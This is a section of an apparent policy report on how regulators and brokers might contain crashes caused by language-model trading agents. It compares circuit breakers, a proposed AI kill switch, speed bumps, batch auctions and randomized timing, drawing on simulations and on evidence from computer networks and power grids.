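A broker could restart trading agents in the same way. If 400 agents in Wang and Saxena's market still wanted to sell after a freeze, and the broker readmitted them evenly over 25 minutes, they would sell 80 shares a second. Informed traders would buy shares at that rate once the price was about $1 too low. Letting all 400 agents sell within four minutes would recreate the crash. Nobody has tested a gradual restart with trading agents. If the bad news were true, it would also be unfair to the customers whose agents were readmitted last.

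### Proposals for an AI halt

UK regulators have begun to consider a halt designed for AI failures. In January 2026, a committee of MPs accused them of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly. The Bank of England rejected the charge in April, saying it was already running simulations and would test AI agents for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

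In her June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) broadened the question to whether regulators have the information and powers to contain what many agents do together. In September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

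The Bank has not published a rule that says what would trigger such a halt or whom it would stop. A switch for faulty models might not respond to the crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation, where no model breaks down and each agent's decision to sell could look reasonable on its own. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, noted that agents could put markets under pressure even when each works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

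Regulators would also have to decide which orders a halt on AI trading would cover. Covering firms that use AI only to make forecasts could remove many of the market's buyers, but if those firms were exempt, any that received the same wrong forecast could keep selling.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. In October 2025, committee member Jonathan Hall said that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets and that its job was to monitor developments (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Use has grown since then, but in a joint survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy, and another 22% reported agents with conditional autonomy. Business Quarter says the committee still thinks agents play a limited role in the most important financial functions.

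Hall has since become more worried. In November 2026, he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). That month, the committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

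A second objection is that existing rules may be enough. Existing circuit breakers respond to a price fall whatever its cause, so regulators do not need to identify AI orders first. After the 2022 energy crisis, the EU required an additional mechanism to limit price swings in energy derivatives. ESMA's *Final Report Intra day Volatility Management Mechanism* (2023) questioned whether this mechanism was suitable for thinly traded markets and suggested that existing circuit breakers could serve the same purpose, although ESMA made that assessment in a calm period.

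As Wang and Saxena point out, US brokers must block orders that exceed preset financial limits, and EU firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. These controls limit what a single firm or customer can do, but they do not detect a thousand customers who each sell a permitted amount.

Regulators could address that gap without a special AI halt. US exchanges could add a fixed reference price to LULD, as in Europe, to catch falls that the moving average misses. Brokers could freeze their customers' agents after a sudden fall and readmit them gradually. The Bank of England could test both ideas in Project Logos, a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. It could also tell only some of the agents about the halt rule and measure whether they sell earlier than the others as the price approaches the threshold.

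## Speed bumps and batch auctions: what slowing agents down achieves

A circuit breaker acts only after the price has moved a long way. Speed bumps and batch auctions slow trading all day, so they might weaken a rush of selling from the start, though exchanges introduced them to protect traders who post bids and asks from slightly faster traders.

### Races to reach an outdated price

Suppose a market maker offers shares at $10.02, and a jump in the E-Mini then makes them worth $10.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer, while other high-frequency traders try to buy at $10.02, hoping to make three cents a share. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the market maker is racing nine equally fast traders, it has only a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time.

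*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that this competition, known as latency arbitrage, is wasteful. Each firm has to spend money on speed because its rivals do. Ordinary investors pay for this, because market makers cover their losses by posting fewer shares and widening the gap between bids and asks.

Most market data leave out orders that arrived too late, so they show only the winner of a race to trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used London Stock Exchange records that include the failed attempts. The sample covers 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Each large company's shares had about one race per minute, and races most often lasted 5–10 millionths of a second. Races made up about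 20% of trading volume, and three firms had over half of the wins and losses.

The average race was worth about half the smallest possible price change. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races together cost about $5 for every $100,000 traded, and that eliminating them would make trading 17% cheaper. Their worldwide estimate of about $5 billion a year is less certain because the records come from one exchange.

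Whether slowing traders down helps depends on which traders are slowed. Shkilko and Sokolov found that when rain disrupts the microwave links that carry prices between Chicago and New York, some latency arbitrage stops and trading costs fall by 2.6%. But trading costs also fell by 2.0% in Sweden when market makers got faster connections. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) cites both results.

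### Equal delays and one-sided delays

The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Delaying every message equally does not change which arrives first. If a buyer's order would have arrived after 100 microseconds and the market maker's cancellation after 110, they now arrive after 450 and 460, so the buyer still trades before the market maker can cancel.

The delay protects a type of hidden order whose price IEX adjusts automatically to follow the best bids and asks on all US exchanges. IEX makes these adjustments without the delay, so it has 350 microseconds to update the order before a fast trader can reach it. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2017 report that put hidden orders at about 80% of IEX's trading.

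Other exchanges delay only the orders that accept an existing bid or ask, and let market makers cancel at once. With a one-sided delay of three milliseconds (thousandths of a second), the market maker's cancellation in the example would arrive after 110 microseconds, well before the buyer's order at 3,100. Eurex, a German exchange, began testing delays of one and three milliseconds on some share options in 2019.

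In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, Khapko and Zoican (2019) recruited 56 students for a trading game to test whether such delays discourage spending on speed. In each round, the first player whose order reached the market won 100 coins, unless a computer acting as the market maker withdrew the prize first. Before the race, players could spend coins to make their orders faster.

| Delay of one to five seconds on average | Share of coins spent on speed |
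|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Everyone, fixed | 75% |
| Everyone, random | 71% |
| Players only, fixed | 60% |
| Players only, random | 59% |

An equal delay made no significant difference to players' spending, but a one-sided delay cut it by about a fifth, and longer one-sided delays cut it further. With a five-second delay, the computer had a 63% chance of withdrawing the prize before any player could reach it. Players still spent more than half of their coins because they were also racing one another.

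Khapko and Zoican expected that a random delay imposed on everyone would increase spending, but the results did not support this. The students had only 28 scored rounds, and professional firms with years to adjust might respond differently.

### The random delay on TSX Alpha

On 21 September 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds. Traders could avoid it by paying a higher fee and posting bids or asks above a minimum size, usually 500 or 700 shares. They could also cancel these orders without the delay.

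Suppose an investor wants 3,000 shares when Alpha and two other exchanges each offer 1,000 at $20.00. The investor's program sends an order to each exchange at the same time. The orders on the other two execute immediately, while the one on Alpha waits. A fast market maker on Alpha sees the two trades, guesses that a large buyer has arrived, and cancels its offer before the third order gets there. The investor then has to pay more for the last 1,000 shares.

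If the delay were always two milliseconds, the program could send the Alpha order two milliseconds early so that all three orders arrived together. Because the delay is random, the Alpha order may arrive too early, which warns market makers on the other exchanges, or too late. This makes it harder for a large investor to trade on all three exchanges at once.

Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the best bid and ask across Canada's main exchanges widened by 0.24 cents after the change. The cost traders actually paid rose by 0.17 cents. Exchanges displayed 17% more shares at the best prices, but large orders were more likely to use up those shares and continue at worse prices. Fast market makers on Alpha gained, while large investors, slower market makers on Alpha and market makers on other exchanges lost. The cost increase was concentrated in higher-priced shares with thin order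 books.

In *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018) found no material change in trading costs across the market. Average trade size rose by about 5% across all exchanges, and from 150 to 260 shares on Alpha. Some large investors who used Alpha heavily paid slightly more, but could build a position with fewer orders.

It is hard to choose between these results. Anderson and colleagues had confidential records that identified trading desks, so they could recognise small investors' orders more reliably. Chen and colleagues dealt better with the fact that Alpha changed its fees on the day it introduced the delay, because they compared Alpha with another exchange that had nearly identical fees. The two exchanges differed only when Alpha had orders that were exempt from the delay. This is good evidence that the delay helped fast market makers, but how much it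 cost everyone else is less certain.

Both studies fit the account of how the delay affects large orders. Anderson and colleagues found that traders who used Alpha heavily became less likely to send orders to several exchanges at once, as we would expect if those orders often failed on Alpha.

Traders can also shorten a random delay that applies to everyone by sending duplicate orders and keeping whichever arrives first. If every delay between one and three milliseconds is equally likely, a single order waits two milliseconds on average, but the fastest of ten copies waits only about 1.2. This would give traders a reason to flood the exchange with extra messages.

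### Clearing orders in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which work like the auction that reopens a paused stock but repeat throughout the day. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as a second, and then executes trades at the price where the number of shares wanted matches the number for sale.

| Order | Shares | Result |
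|---|---|---|
| Buy at up to $10.05 | 300 | Buys 300 at $10.02 |
| Buy at up to $10.02 | 100 | Buys 100 at $10.02 |
| Sell at $9.98 or more | 200 | Sells 200 at $10.02 |
| Sell at $10.02 or more | 200 | Sells 200 at $10.02 |
| Sell at $10.04 or more | 300 | Waits for the next auction |

The batch auction clears at $10.02, where buyers want 400 shares and sellers offer 400. At $10.01, only 200 shares would be for sale, and at $10.03, buyers would want only 300. The order of arrival within the interval does not affect the result. In continuous trading it would, because the first buyer and the first seller would trade at $10.05 if the buyer's order arrived first and at $9.98 if the seller's did.

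Batches also reduce the value of tiny differences in speed. A trader who is ten microseconds faster than a market maker can exploit that lead only if news arrives in the last ten microseconds of the interval. When auctions are a second apart, the chance of this is one in 100,000. If several traders notice an outdated offer earlier in the interval, they have to outbid one another for it, so the price rises towards what the shares are worth.

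### Taiwan's switch away from batches

Taiwan provides the best real test, although the change there went in the opposite direction. The Taiwan Stock Exchange had held an auction every five seconds since 2014, and on 23 March 2020 it switched to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared 100 of its largest stocks with similar stocks in South Korea, where the trading system had not changed. To avoid the worst of the pandemic's first market shock, they compared the months from November through January, before the switch, with May through July, after it.

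| Measure | Estimated effect of leaving batches |
|---|---|
| Price movement against market makers within 15 seconds of a trade | +36.4% |
| Gap between best bid and ask | +13.3% |
| Cost of trading immediately | +5.1% |
| What market makers kept after those price movements | −10.9% |
| Difference between the day's highest and lowest prices | +5.4% |
| Shares traded | +5.8% |

As predicted, market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders. They passed on only part of these losses, perhaps because continuous trading let them adjust their holdings more quickly or brought in competitors. In the stocks that traded least, the two effects cancelled out and trading costs did not change. Prices did not become clearly better or worse at reflecting information.

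Investors therefore paid more, while the exchange earned more in trading fees from the extra volume. In a later version of the study, which Shkilko presented at the University of Technology Sydney in 2022, some ordinary trading disappeared, but additional arbitrage more than replaced it. The extra fees could explain why few exchanges choose batches even if their customers would benefit.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) uses Hong Kong as a comparison and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports smaller gaps between bids and asks and more stable prices after the switch to continuous trading. The result could differ because Citadel Securities is a market maker and may benefit from continuous trading, or because of the choice of comparison market.

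The timing makes any estimate uncertain. The market had lost $340 billion in value in the two weeks before the switch, according to the Taipei Times (2020). The Taiwan Stock Exchange also introduced new order types on the same day and adjusted its rule for interrupting trading after large price moves.

Even if the estimates are right, the effect on volatility was small. Before the switch, the average stock's highest price of the day was about 1.6% above its lowest, so a 5.4% increase in that gap adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. This is weak evidence about whether batch auctions would prevent a crash.

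### Replaying crashes as auctions

*On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (Jagannathan, 2019) examines two crashes in the shares of a large Indian company. On both 19 and 22 May 2006, the price fell by more than 3% and recovered by more than 3% within 15 minutes. Jagannathan took every order and cancellation from those days and calculated what would have happened if the exchange had matched the orders in batch auctions.

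With auctions one second apart, prices and volumes would have been almost the same as in the real market. With one-minute auctions, the day's highest price on 22 May would have been 14% above the lowest instead of about 30%, and on 19 May it would have been 13% above instead of 17%. More bids would also have been waiting in the order book before the fall on 22 May, because orders would have had time to collect between auctions.

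The longer interval reduced trading volume by about 20%. Foreign institutions lost less, but the smallest traders' losses were about two-thirds larger on both crash days. Some of them had profited in the real market by buying from people who needed to sell quickly, and the auctions gave them fewer chances to do so.

The replay assumes that everyone would have sent the same orders at the same times. Traders who saw a smaller fall might have sold less, but they might also have bought less because the price was higher. The replay therefore leaves out the feedback loop. Two crashes in one stock are also a small sample.

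An accident also provides some evidence. On 24 January 2023, more than 250 US stocks began trading without their usual opening auction. Prices swung wildly and exchanges had to cancel many trades, according to Axios' *The stock market is broken* (2023). But an opening auction handles orders that have built up overnight, so it does more than an auction every second could do in the middle of the day.

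### Short delays and slow decisions

The speed bumps on exchanges are far too short to affect language-model agents. Of the speed bumps in operation that Khapko and Zoican listed in 2019, the longest was nine milliseconds. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, each agent decides once every four minutes, which is nearly 27,000 times as long. If 400 agents read a false headline and sell over the next four minutes, a nine-millisecond delay only postpones the selling by nine milliseconds.

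IEX's delay would give little protection even to trading programs that react within a millisecond. Over the 21 rounds of the earlier loop with a gain of 0.8, it would add only about seven milliseconds in total, far too little time for human buyers to step in.

A much longer equal delay would leave the price out of date without spreading the orders out. If agents all sell within one minute and the exchange holds every order for four minutes, the orders still arrive within one minute of each other. Until they arrive, the price does not reflect those sales, so other agents would be acting on old information, like the tasks that all join a queue listed as empty.

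Making agents decide less often is more useful than delaying their orders, because it limits how many shares they can sell per second. Wang and Saxena varied how often 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions while an outside seller sold 220,000 shares over five minutes. The middle columns of the table compare their results with a simple estimate, which assumes that every agent sells its 300 shares within one decision cycle and that informed traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

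| Decision cycle | Shares sold per second, including the outside sale | Estimated fall | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 1,233 | 15% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 1,733 | 22% | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 2,733 | 34% | 35.9% |

The estimate is close to the simulated result in each case, which suggests that the pace of selling explains most of the difference. A smaller shock, an outside sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, caused a fall of 6.6% when agents decided every 240 seconds and 24.2% when they decided every 60 seconds.

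An exchange cannot easily impose a slower decision cycle, because it does not know when an agent last made a decision. A broker could impose one by limiting how often each customer's agent may trade. Without such a limit, owners have reason to choose faster agents to sell before the others, even if the group as a whole does not benefit, as in the race between high-frequency traders.

### When slowness holds back buyers

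The simulation slows only the agents, while the informed traders still respond every second. A rule that slowed everyone could lose the benefit. With a 60-second cycle, 400 agents can sell 2,000 shares a second, and informed traders buy that many only when the price is $25 too low. With a 240-second cycle, the agents can sell only a quarter as fast, and the discount falls to about $6. But if the same rule also made the informed traders buy a quarter as fast, the discount would be $25 again.

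The simulation does not include such a rule, but Wang and Saxena tested a market with half as many informed traders. Without any agents, the outside sale then caused a fall of 18.4%, compared with 9.2% in the main version. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall was 31.6%. Weak buying can therefore lower prices nearly as much as fast selling.

In real markets, the fastest firms sometimes buy during a fall, as Brogaard and colleagues found for sharp moves in a single share. A fixed delay applies whatever kind of fall is under way, so it could make a fall in one share worse by keeping these firms out, though it might help when many shares fall together and the same firms add to the selling.

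The safest approach would slow agents that tend to sell together without slowing buyers, but the same agent can both buy and sell, as the Gemini agents did in the simulation. A broker could limit only sell orders, but some customers would then have to wait to sell while the price falls.

### One-sided batches and shared clocks

A batch auction works well when buyers and sellers arrive together. If 200 agents each want to buy 300 shares and another 200 each want to sell 300, their orders can offset each other without moving the price. In continuous trading, a run of sell orders might arrive first and lower the price, which could cause other agents to sell before the buyers arrive.

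When all 400 agents want to sell, none of them place buy orders to offset the sales. Over one minute, the informed traders in Wang and Saxena's market would buy 4,800 shares for each dollar of discount, so selling 120,000 shares in one auction would still require a discount of about $25. The auction gives every seller the same price, which removes the reward for selling first within the interval, but sellers who expect a lower price in the next auction would still hurry to join this one.

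Agents can limit the damage by setting a minimum price when they sell. A sell order with a minimum of $95 would stay unfilled if the auction price were $75, whereas an order to sell at any price would add to the fall. The agents in the simulation sold at any price. Batch auctions would protect a market from such agents only if the interval between auctions were long enough for more buyers to arrive.

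Fixed intervals between auctions can also lead agents to trade at the same time. If 400 agents decide every four minutes at staggered times, about 100 of them act before each one-minute auction. They sell 30,000 shares, which requires a discount of about $6. But the price now changes only once a minute, so owners have little reason to check it at any other time. If all 400 agents came to react to the same auction result, they would sell 120,000 shares in the next auction, and the discount would be $25.

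The London Stock Exchange's Turquoise platform has held some of its auctions at random times, which makes it harder for aggressive traders to target them, according to Markets Media. Random timing could stop agents from timing their orders to a known deadline, but it would not separate orders that are already waiting. Spreading those out would require a different delay for each agent.

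## Randomized timing: evidence from networks, power grids and simulated markets

Giving each agent its own random delay is an old remedy in computing, where machines have checked shared sources on timers for decades. Machines that affect one another's timing can drift into step, so starting them at different moments often doesn't keep them apart, although engineers used to assume it would.

### How separate timers fall into step

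*The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) explains how routers, the machines that pass data between networks, become synchronized. Many routers regularly send one another a list of the destinations they can reach. Each router at Floyd and Jacobson's laboratory sent its list every two minutes, and in 1988 they noticed that within hours of a restart, all the routers were sending at the same moment.

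This happens because a router sets its timer for the next message only after finishing its current work, which includes processing any messages that have just arrived. Suppose a router needs 0.11 seconds to prepare a message or to process one. Router A's timer runs out, and router B's runs out 0.05 seconds later. Each router has to prepare its own message and process the other's, so both finish 0.22 seconds after A started and set their next timers at the same moment.

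A pair also takes slightly longer over each round than a lone router, because a lone router has only its own message to finish before it resets its timer. The pair therefore falls a little further behind the other routers each round until its timing coincides with that of a third router, which joins the group and slows it further. In one simulation of 20 routers with timers of about two minutes, all 20 were in step within about a day. Another run with the same settings but different random numbers stayed out of step throughout.

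Random variation in the timers can break a group up. Suppose a timer can run up to r seconds early or late, and each message takes c seconds. The earliest router in a group of i escapes if no other timer in the group runs out within c seconds of its own. Floyd and Jacobson estimate the chance of this in any round as

(1 − c/2r)ⁱ

Suppose 20 synchronized routers each take 0.11 seconds to process a routing message. If each router's timer varies randomly by up to 0.1 seconds in either direction, the chance that a router leaves the group in a given round is about one in nine million, so the group would last for decades. If the timer varies by up to 1.1 seconds, the chance is 36%, and the group soon breaks up. Floyd and Jacobson recommend making the maximum variation at least ten times the processing time. Varying each interval between half and one and a half times its average should prevent synchronization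 whatever the other settings.

The change from separate to synchronized timers is abrupt. In the router model, adding a single router can turn a network that is almost never synchronized into one that almost always is, so a test of a small fleet is a poor guide to how a slightly larger one will behave. The model is better at explaining this jump than at predicting where it occurs, because its estimates of how long routers take to synchronize or separate were two or three times the times seen in simulation.

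Engineers could instead remove the coupling between routers by using timers that ignore each router's workload. But routers that restart together after a power cut would then stay synchronized indefinitely. Random intervals deal with both the coupling and the simultaneous restarts.

The evidence that synchronized routers harmed real traffic is less direct. In May 1992, Floyd and Jacobson sent test messages in series of a thousand, about one per second, from Berkeley to MIT and other sites. At least 3% of those sent to MIT or Harvard were lost, and in one series to MIT the losses came every 90 seconds. The cause was a group of routers that stopped forwarding traffic while they processed large updates, but nobody had direct evidence that the updates were synchronized.

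Trading agents could synchronize in a similar way if they depend on the same busy server. Suppose each agent starts its next four-minute wait when it receives an answer from a language model. If the model's server stalls and then answers hundreds of agents at once, they will all read the market together four minutes later. Floyd and Jacobson describe a comparable case in an early version of the Sprite operating system, whose clients checked a file server every 30 seconds. After the server failed, many clients began their recovery procedures at the same time, which delayed the recovery. Server delays do not affect the timing of Wang and Saxena's simulated agents, so their simulation does not test whether trading agents would synchronize this way.

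### Retries that arrive together

When a request to a server fails, the program that sent it usually tries again. If thousands of requests fail at the same moment, thousands of programs may try again at the same moment, which engineers call a retry storm. The standard remedy is exponential backoff with jitter. Exponential backoff doubles the longest possible wait after each failure, and jitter makes the actual wait random. In a common version, a client that has failed n times waits for a random time between zero and

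min(cap, base × 2ⁿ⁻¹)

The table uses a base of one second and a cap of 60 seconds.

| Failures so far | Wait without jitter | Wait with jitter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 0–1 second |
| 2 | 2 seconds | 0–2 seconds |
| 3 | 4 seconds | 0–4 seconds |
| 4 | 8 seconds | 0–8 seconds |
| 7 or more | 60 seconds | 0–60 seconds |

Suppose 1,000 clients fail together and the server can answer 100 requests a second. Without jitter, all 1,000 retry after exactly one second, and those that fail again retry together two seconds later. The gaps between waves grow, but each wave still arrives all at once. With jitter, the retries spread over a longer and longer period until the server can keep up. This works without a count of the other clients, because each client widens its range of possible delays whenever a retry fails.

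A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 shows what can happen without this protection. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, someone added a policy entry with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control, the program that checks customers' requests against these policies, read the entry in every region and crashed repeatedly.

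Recovery caused a second problem when copies of Service Control restarting in the larger regions all accessed the same database table and overloaded it. The report, in a part reproduced by Google customer Ventrata, attributes the overload to a lack of randomized exponential backoff. Engineers limited the restarts and moved traffic to other databases, but full recovery in one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

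This is Google's own diagnosis, and Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) points out that outside readers lack the context to understand how the faulty change came about. Backoff would have helped only with the recovery, since the blank fields crashed every copy that read them, however long it waited. Google had introduced the new code region by region, but the policy entry reached every region at once. Sending the entry to the regions an hour apart might have limited the first failure, because engineers could have removed it after the first crash.

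### Failures that outlast their trigger

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes a kind of failure that continues after its original cause has gone. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700 new ones. Clients give up on a request after one second and resend it once. The server works through its queue in order and cannot tell which clients have given up.

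A two-second interruption leaves at least 1,400 requests waiting, more than the server can handle in a second. Every answer now arrives too late, so every client sends its request twice. The server then receives 1,400 requests a second, and the queue keeps growing after the interruption ends. With fewer than 500 new requests a second, the server could have handled the doubled load and cleared the queue.

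*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls a system vulnerable when it works normally but a disturbance could push it into such a state. The server in the example is vulnerable whenever it receives between 500 and 1,000 new requests a second. According to Brooker (2021), Bronson and colleagues regard the loop that sustains the failure, rather than the trigger, as the root cause. Brooker thinks they overstate how new the idea is, because control engineers and researchers in other fields already know the problem well.

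Jitter cannot help this server recover. Each client still sends two requests, however long it waits between them, so the average load stays at 1,400 a second. Engineers have to stop the retries, turn away new requests or empty the queue. Emptying the queue once would be enough, because answers would then arrive in time and clients would not retry.

Huang and colleagues (2022) searched more than 600 public incident reports for such failures and found 21. Retries helped sustain over half of them, and the failures most commonly lasted 4–10 hours. Typical failures may be shorter, because companies are more likely to publish reports on their worst outages.

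AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business. Late on 19 October 2025, a software fault deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. One of these services manages the physical servers that Amazon rents out. It keeps a record for each server, called a lease, which it must renew every few minutes. Without the database, it could not renew the leases.

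| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB becomes unreachable, and leases start to expire |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore DynamoDB's addresses |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the lease managers |
| 5:28 a.m. | The service has a lease on every server again |

When the database returned, the service began replacing the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The service made no progress until engineers reduced its workload and cleared the queues by restarting the machines. This part of the failure lasted for three hours after the database outage that triggered it had ended.

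The same outage also produced a misleading status signal. Because some new servers began work before their network settings had arrived, they failed one health check and passed the next. Automatic systems repeatedly removed and restored working capacity until engineers switched off part of the automation at 9:36 a.m. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity one of its load balancers can remove in such cases. It also plans to admit new work more slowly when queues are long.

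In a market, unlike at the server, new buyers can arrive while the sellers wait. The server's capacity is fixed, so a longer wait does not help it answer more requests in total.

### One cut-off for a fleet of solar panels

The frequency of an electricity grid is a signal that every connected device can measure. Continental Europe's grid runs at 50 Hz, and the frequency rises when power stations supply more electricity than people use. In the 2000s, German technical rules required small solar installations to switch off as soon as the frequency passed 50.2 Hz.

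The rule did little harm while solar power was rare. By the end of 2011, Germany had about 25 gigawatts of solar panels, while the continental grid kept enough fast reserves to replace a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. On a sunny day, a modest rise in frequency could have switched off far more solar power than the reserves could replace, turning a small surplus of electricity into a large shortage.

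Germany dealt with this by changing the cut-off frequency instead of adding a delay. Under a transitional rule in 2011, manufacturers could give different installations different cut-offs between 50.3 and 51.5 Hz. Since 2012, new installations have reduced their output gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2. A 2012 ordinance, the Systemstabilitätsverordnung, also required grid operators to have about 315,000 existing installations adjusted.

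Suppose installations producing 10 gigawatts follow one of these rules and the frequency rises to 50.4 Hz. The grid loses all 10 gigawatts with the original cut-off, but about 0.8 gigawatts with either cut-offs spread evenly from 50.3 to 51.5 Hz or the gradual reduction. Each reduction also lowers the frequency, so the other installations may never need to respond.

Spreading thresholds works less well in a market because each sale pushes the price towards the next agent's threshold. Suppose programs hold $20 billion of shares, every $1 billion of selling lowers the price by 0.2%, and the price has just fallen 3%. The table shows what happens if outside selling then lowers it another 1%.

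| Thresholds | Sales for each further 1% fall | Loop gain | Total further fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at a 3% fall | All $20 billion at once | – | 5% |
| Spread evenly from 3% to 8% | $4 billion | 0.8 | 5% |
| Spread evenly from 3% to 13% | $2 billion | 0.4 | 1.7% |

The narrower spread of thresholds slows the cascade but does not make it smaller. Varying the thresholds reduces the total fall only if they are spread widely enough that the price stops falling before it reaches all of them.

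### A random delay for car chargers

Many electricity tariffs become cheaper at a fixed time of night, so electric car owners have reason to schedule charging for that minute, and many cars can start at once. In Great Britain, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to wait for a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before they start charging or change their charging rate. Chargers must also support delays of up to 30 minutes, and the owner can cancel the delay.

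If a million chargers each started drawing seven kilowatts at the same moment, demand would jump by seven gigawatts. If each charger instead waited a random time of up to ten minutes, demand would rise by about 12 megawatts per second. It would still reach seven gigawatts, so the same generating capacity would be needed, but power stations would have time to increase their output. Drivers would lose an average of five minutes from a whole night of charging.

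The two grid rules are better evidence of what engineers consider necessary than of how well randomization works. Germany acted before a mass switch-off had happened, and nobody can observe British demand with the same chargers but no delay. The arithmetic is fairly reliable, though, because a device's response is written into its software. A language model's reaction to a falling price is much harder to predict.

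### Spreading out sales in a simulated market

The figures in the next table were calculated for this report from the settings of Wang and Saxena's market and are not results of their simulation. Agents again sell 300 shares each, now spread evenly over a set period, and buyers take 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

| Period | Discount with 400 agents | Discount with 800 agents |
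|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | $6.25 | $12.50 |
| 600 seconds | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| 1,200 seconds | $1.25 | $2.50 |

Doubling the number of agents doubles the discount, so a delay long enough now may be too short once more agents are trading. To choose the delay, a broker would need to know how many similar agents trade the same stock, including those at other brokers. Exponential backoff avoids this problem for servers because clients widen the range of possible delays after each failed request. A trading agent has no equivalent of a failed request, although its broker could widen the range as the agents' combined selling grew.

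Random delays also spread sales less evenly than the table assumes. By the same arithmetic, 200 agents selling over 240 seconds would lower the price by only about $3, but 92% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents ended in a crash, partly because orders bunched together by chance.

When the researchers made the market two to ten times as deep and increased the number of agents in proportion, the same average pace of selling caused a crash in at most 24% of runs. A larger population spreads its orders more evenly. A broker could get some of this benefit with a small fleet by giving each agent its own evenly spaced time slot instead of a random delay.

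Wang and Saxena tested two ways of spreading out orders. In one, each agent had its own decision cycle, drawn at random between 60 and 600 seconds. In the other, agents kept the 240-second cycle but split each sale into two or four equal orders. The table shows how often a false headline caused a crash.

| Timing | 200 agents | 400 agents | 600 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240-second cycle, one order | 87–93% | 100% | 100% |
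| 240-second cycle, two orders | 13–17% | 100% | 100% |
| 240-second cycle, four orders | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random cycles, one order | 0% | 13% | 97% |

Random cycles and split orders both raised the number of agents needed for a crash, but neither removed the danger. Splitting probably helps because small orders move the price less when they happen to arrive together, and because the selling builds up more gradually. With 400 agents, there were too many shares for sale within a few minutes.

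The slower pace of selling can explain most of the benefit of random cycles. In the main version, the first sales come four minutes after the headline, which suggests that an agent takes one full cycle to act on the headline. If that also holds with random cycles, 400 agents sell at most about 154 shares a second on average, the same pace as about 123 agents on the 240-second cycle. Crashes occurred in 2% of runs with 100 agents on that cycle and 30% with 150, so a rate of 13% is about what one would expect from the pace alone.

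With 600 agents, the peak is about 231 shares a second, the same as with 185 agents on the 240-second cycle. The selling also lasts longer, which leaves more time for orders to bunch by chance.

Spreading orders out also helped when the fall began elsewhere. 400 DeepSeek agents had deepened the larger outside crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The fall was 13.3% with random cycles, 13.2% when each sale was split into two orders, and 11.2% when it was split into four. Splitting sales into four therefore removed about three-quarters of the extra fall, but it prevented none of the crashes that followed the headline with the same number of agents.

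### Delayed reading, delayed action and varied thresholds

Jitter can delay either when agents read a signal or when they act on it. Suppose a fleet of agents is using a slow server whose backup is idle. If each agent waits before reading the status page, those that read it late can see that the backup is filling up and stay where they are. If all the agents read the page at once and then wait before moving, the late ones still move to a backup that is already full. Mitzenmacher found the same advantage to staggered reading in queues where tasks saw information of different ages.

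An agent that delays its action can avoid this mistake by rereading the signal just before acting. After a false headline, rereading may also reveal a correction. But rereading a falling price could make matters worse for agents that are more likely to sell after a larger fall, like those running on DeepSeek.

Neither kind of jitter helps much if the signal lasts longer than the delay. When a market has been volatile for a week, agents that check it ten minutes apart all see nearly the same volatility. If the agents have different thresholds for selling, some of them do not sell at all, no matter when they check.

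Kohli compared such changes in the simulated market of agents that manage clients' savings. The agents managed 5% of the market. The table shows how each change affected clients' risk-adjusted yearly returns and the worst five-day falls that the agents' own trading caused.

| Change | Worst five-day falls | Clients' yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% | +0.40 points |
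| Vary the settings of the risk rules | −52% | −0.02 points |
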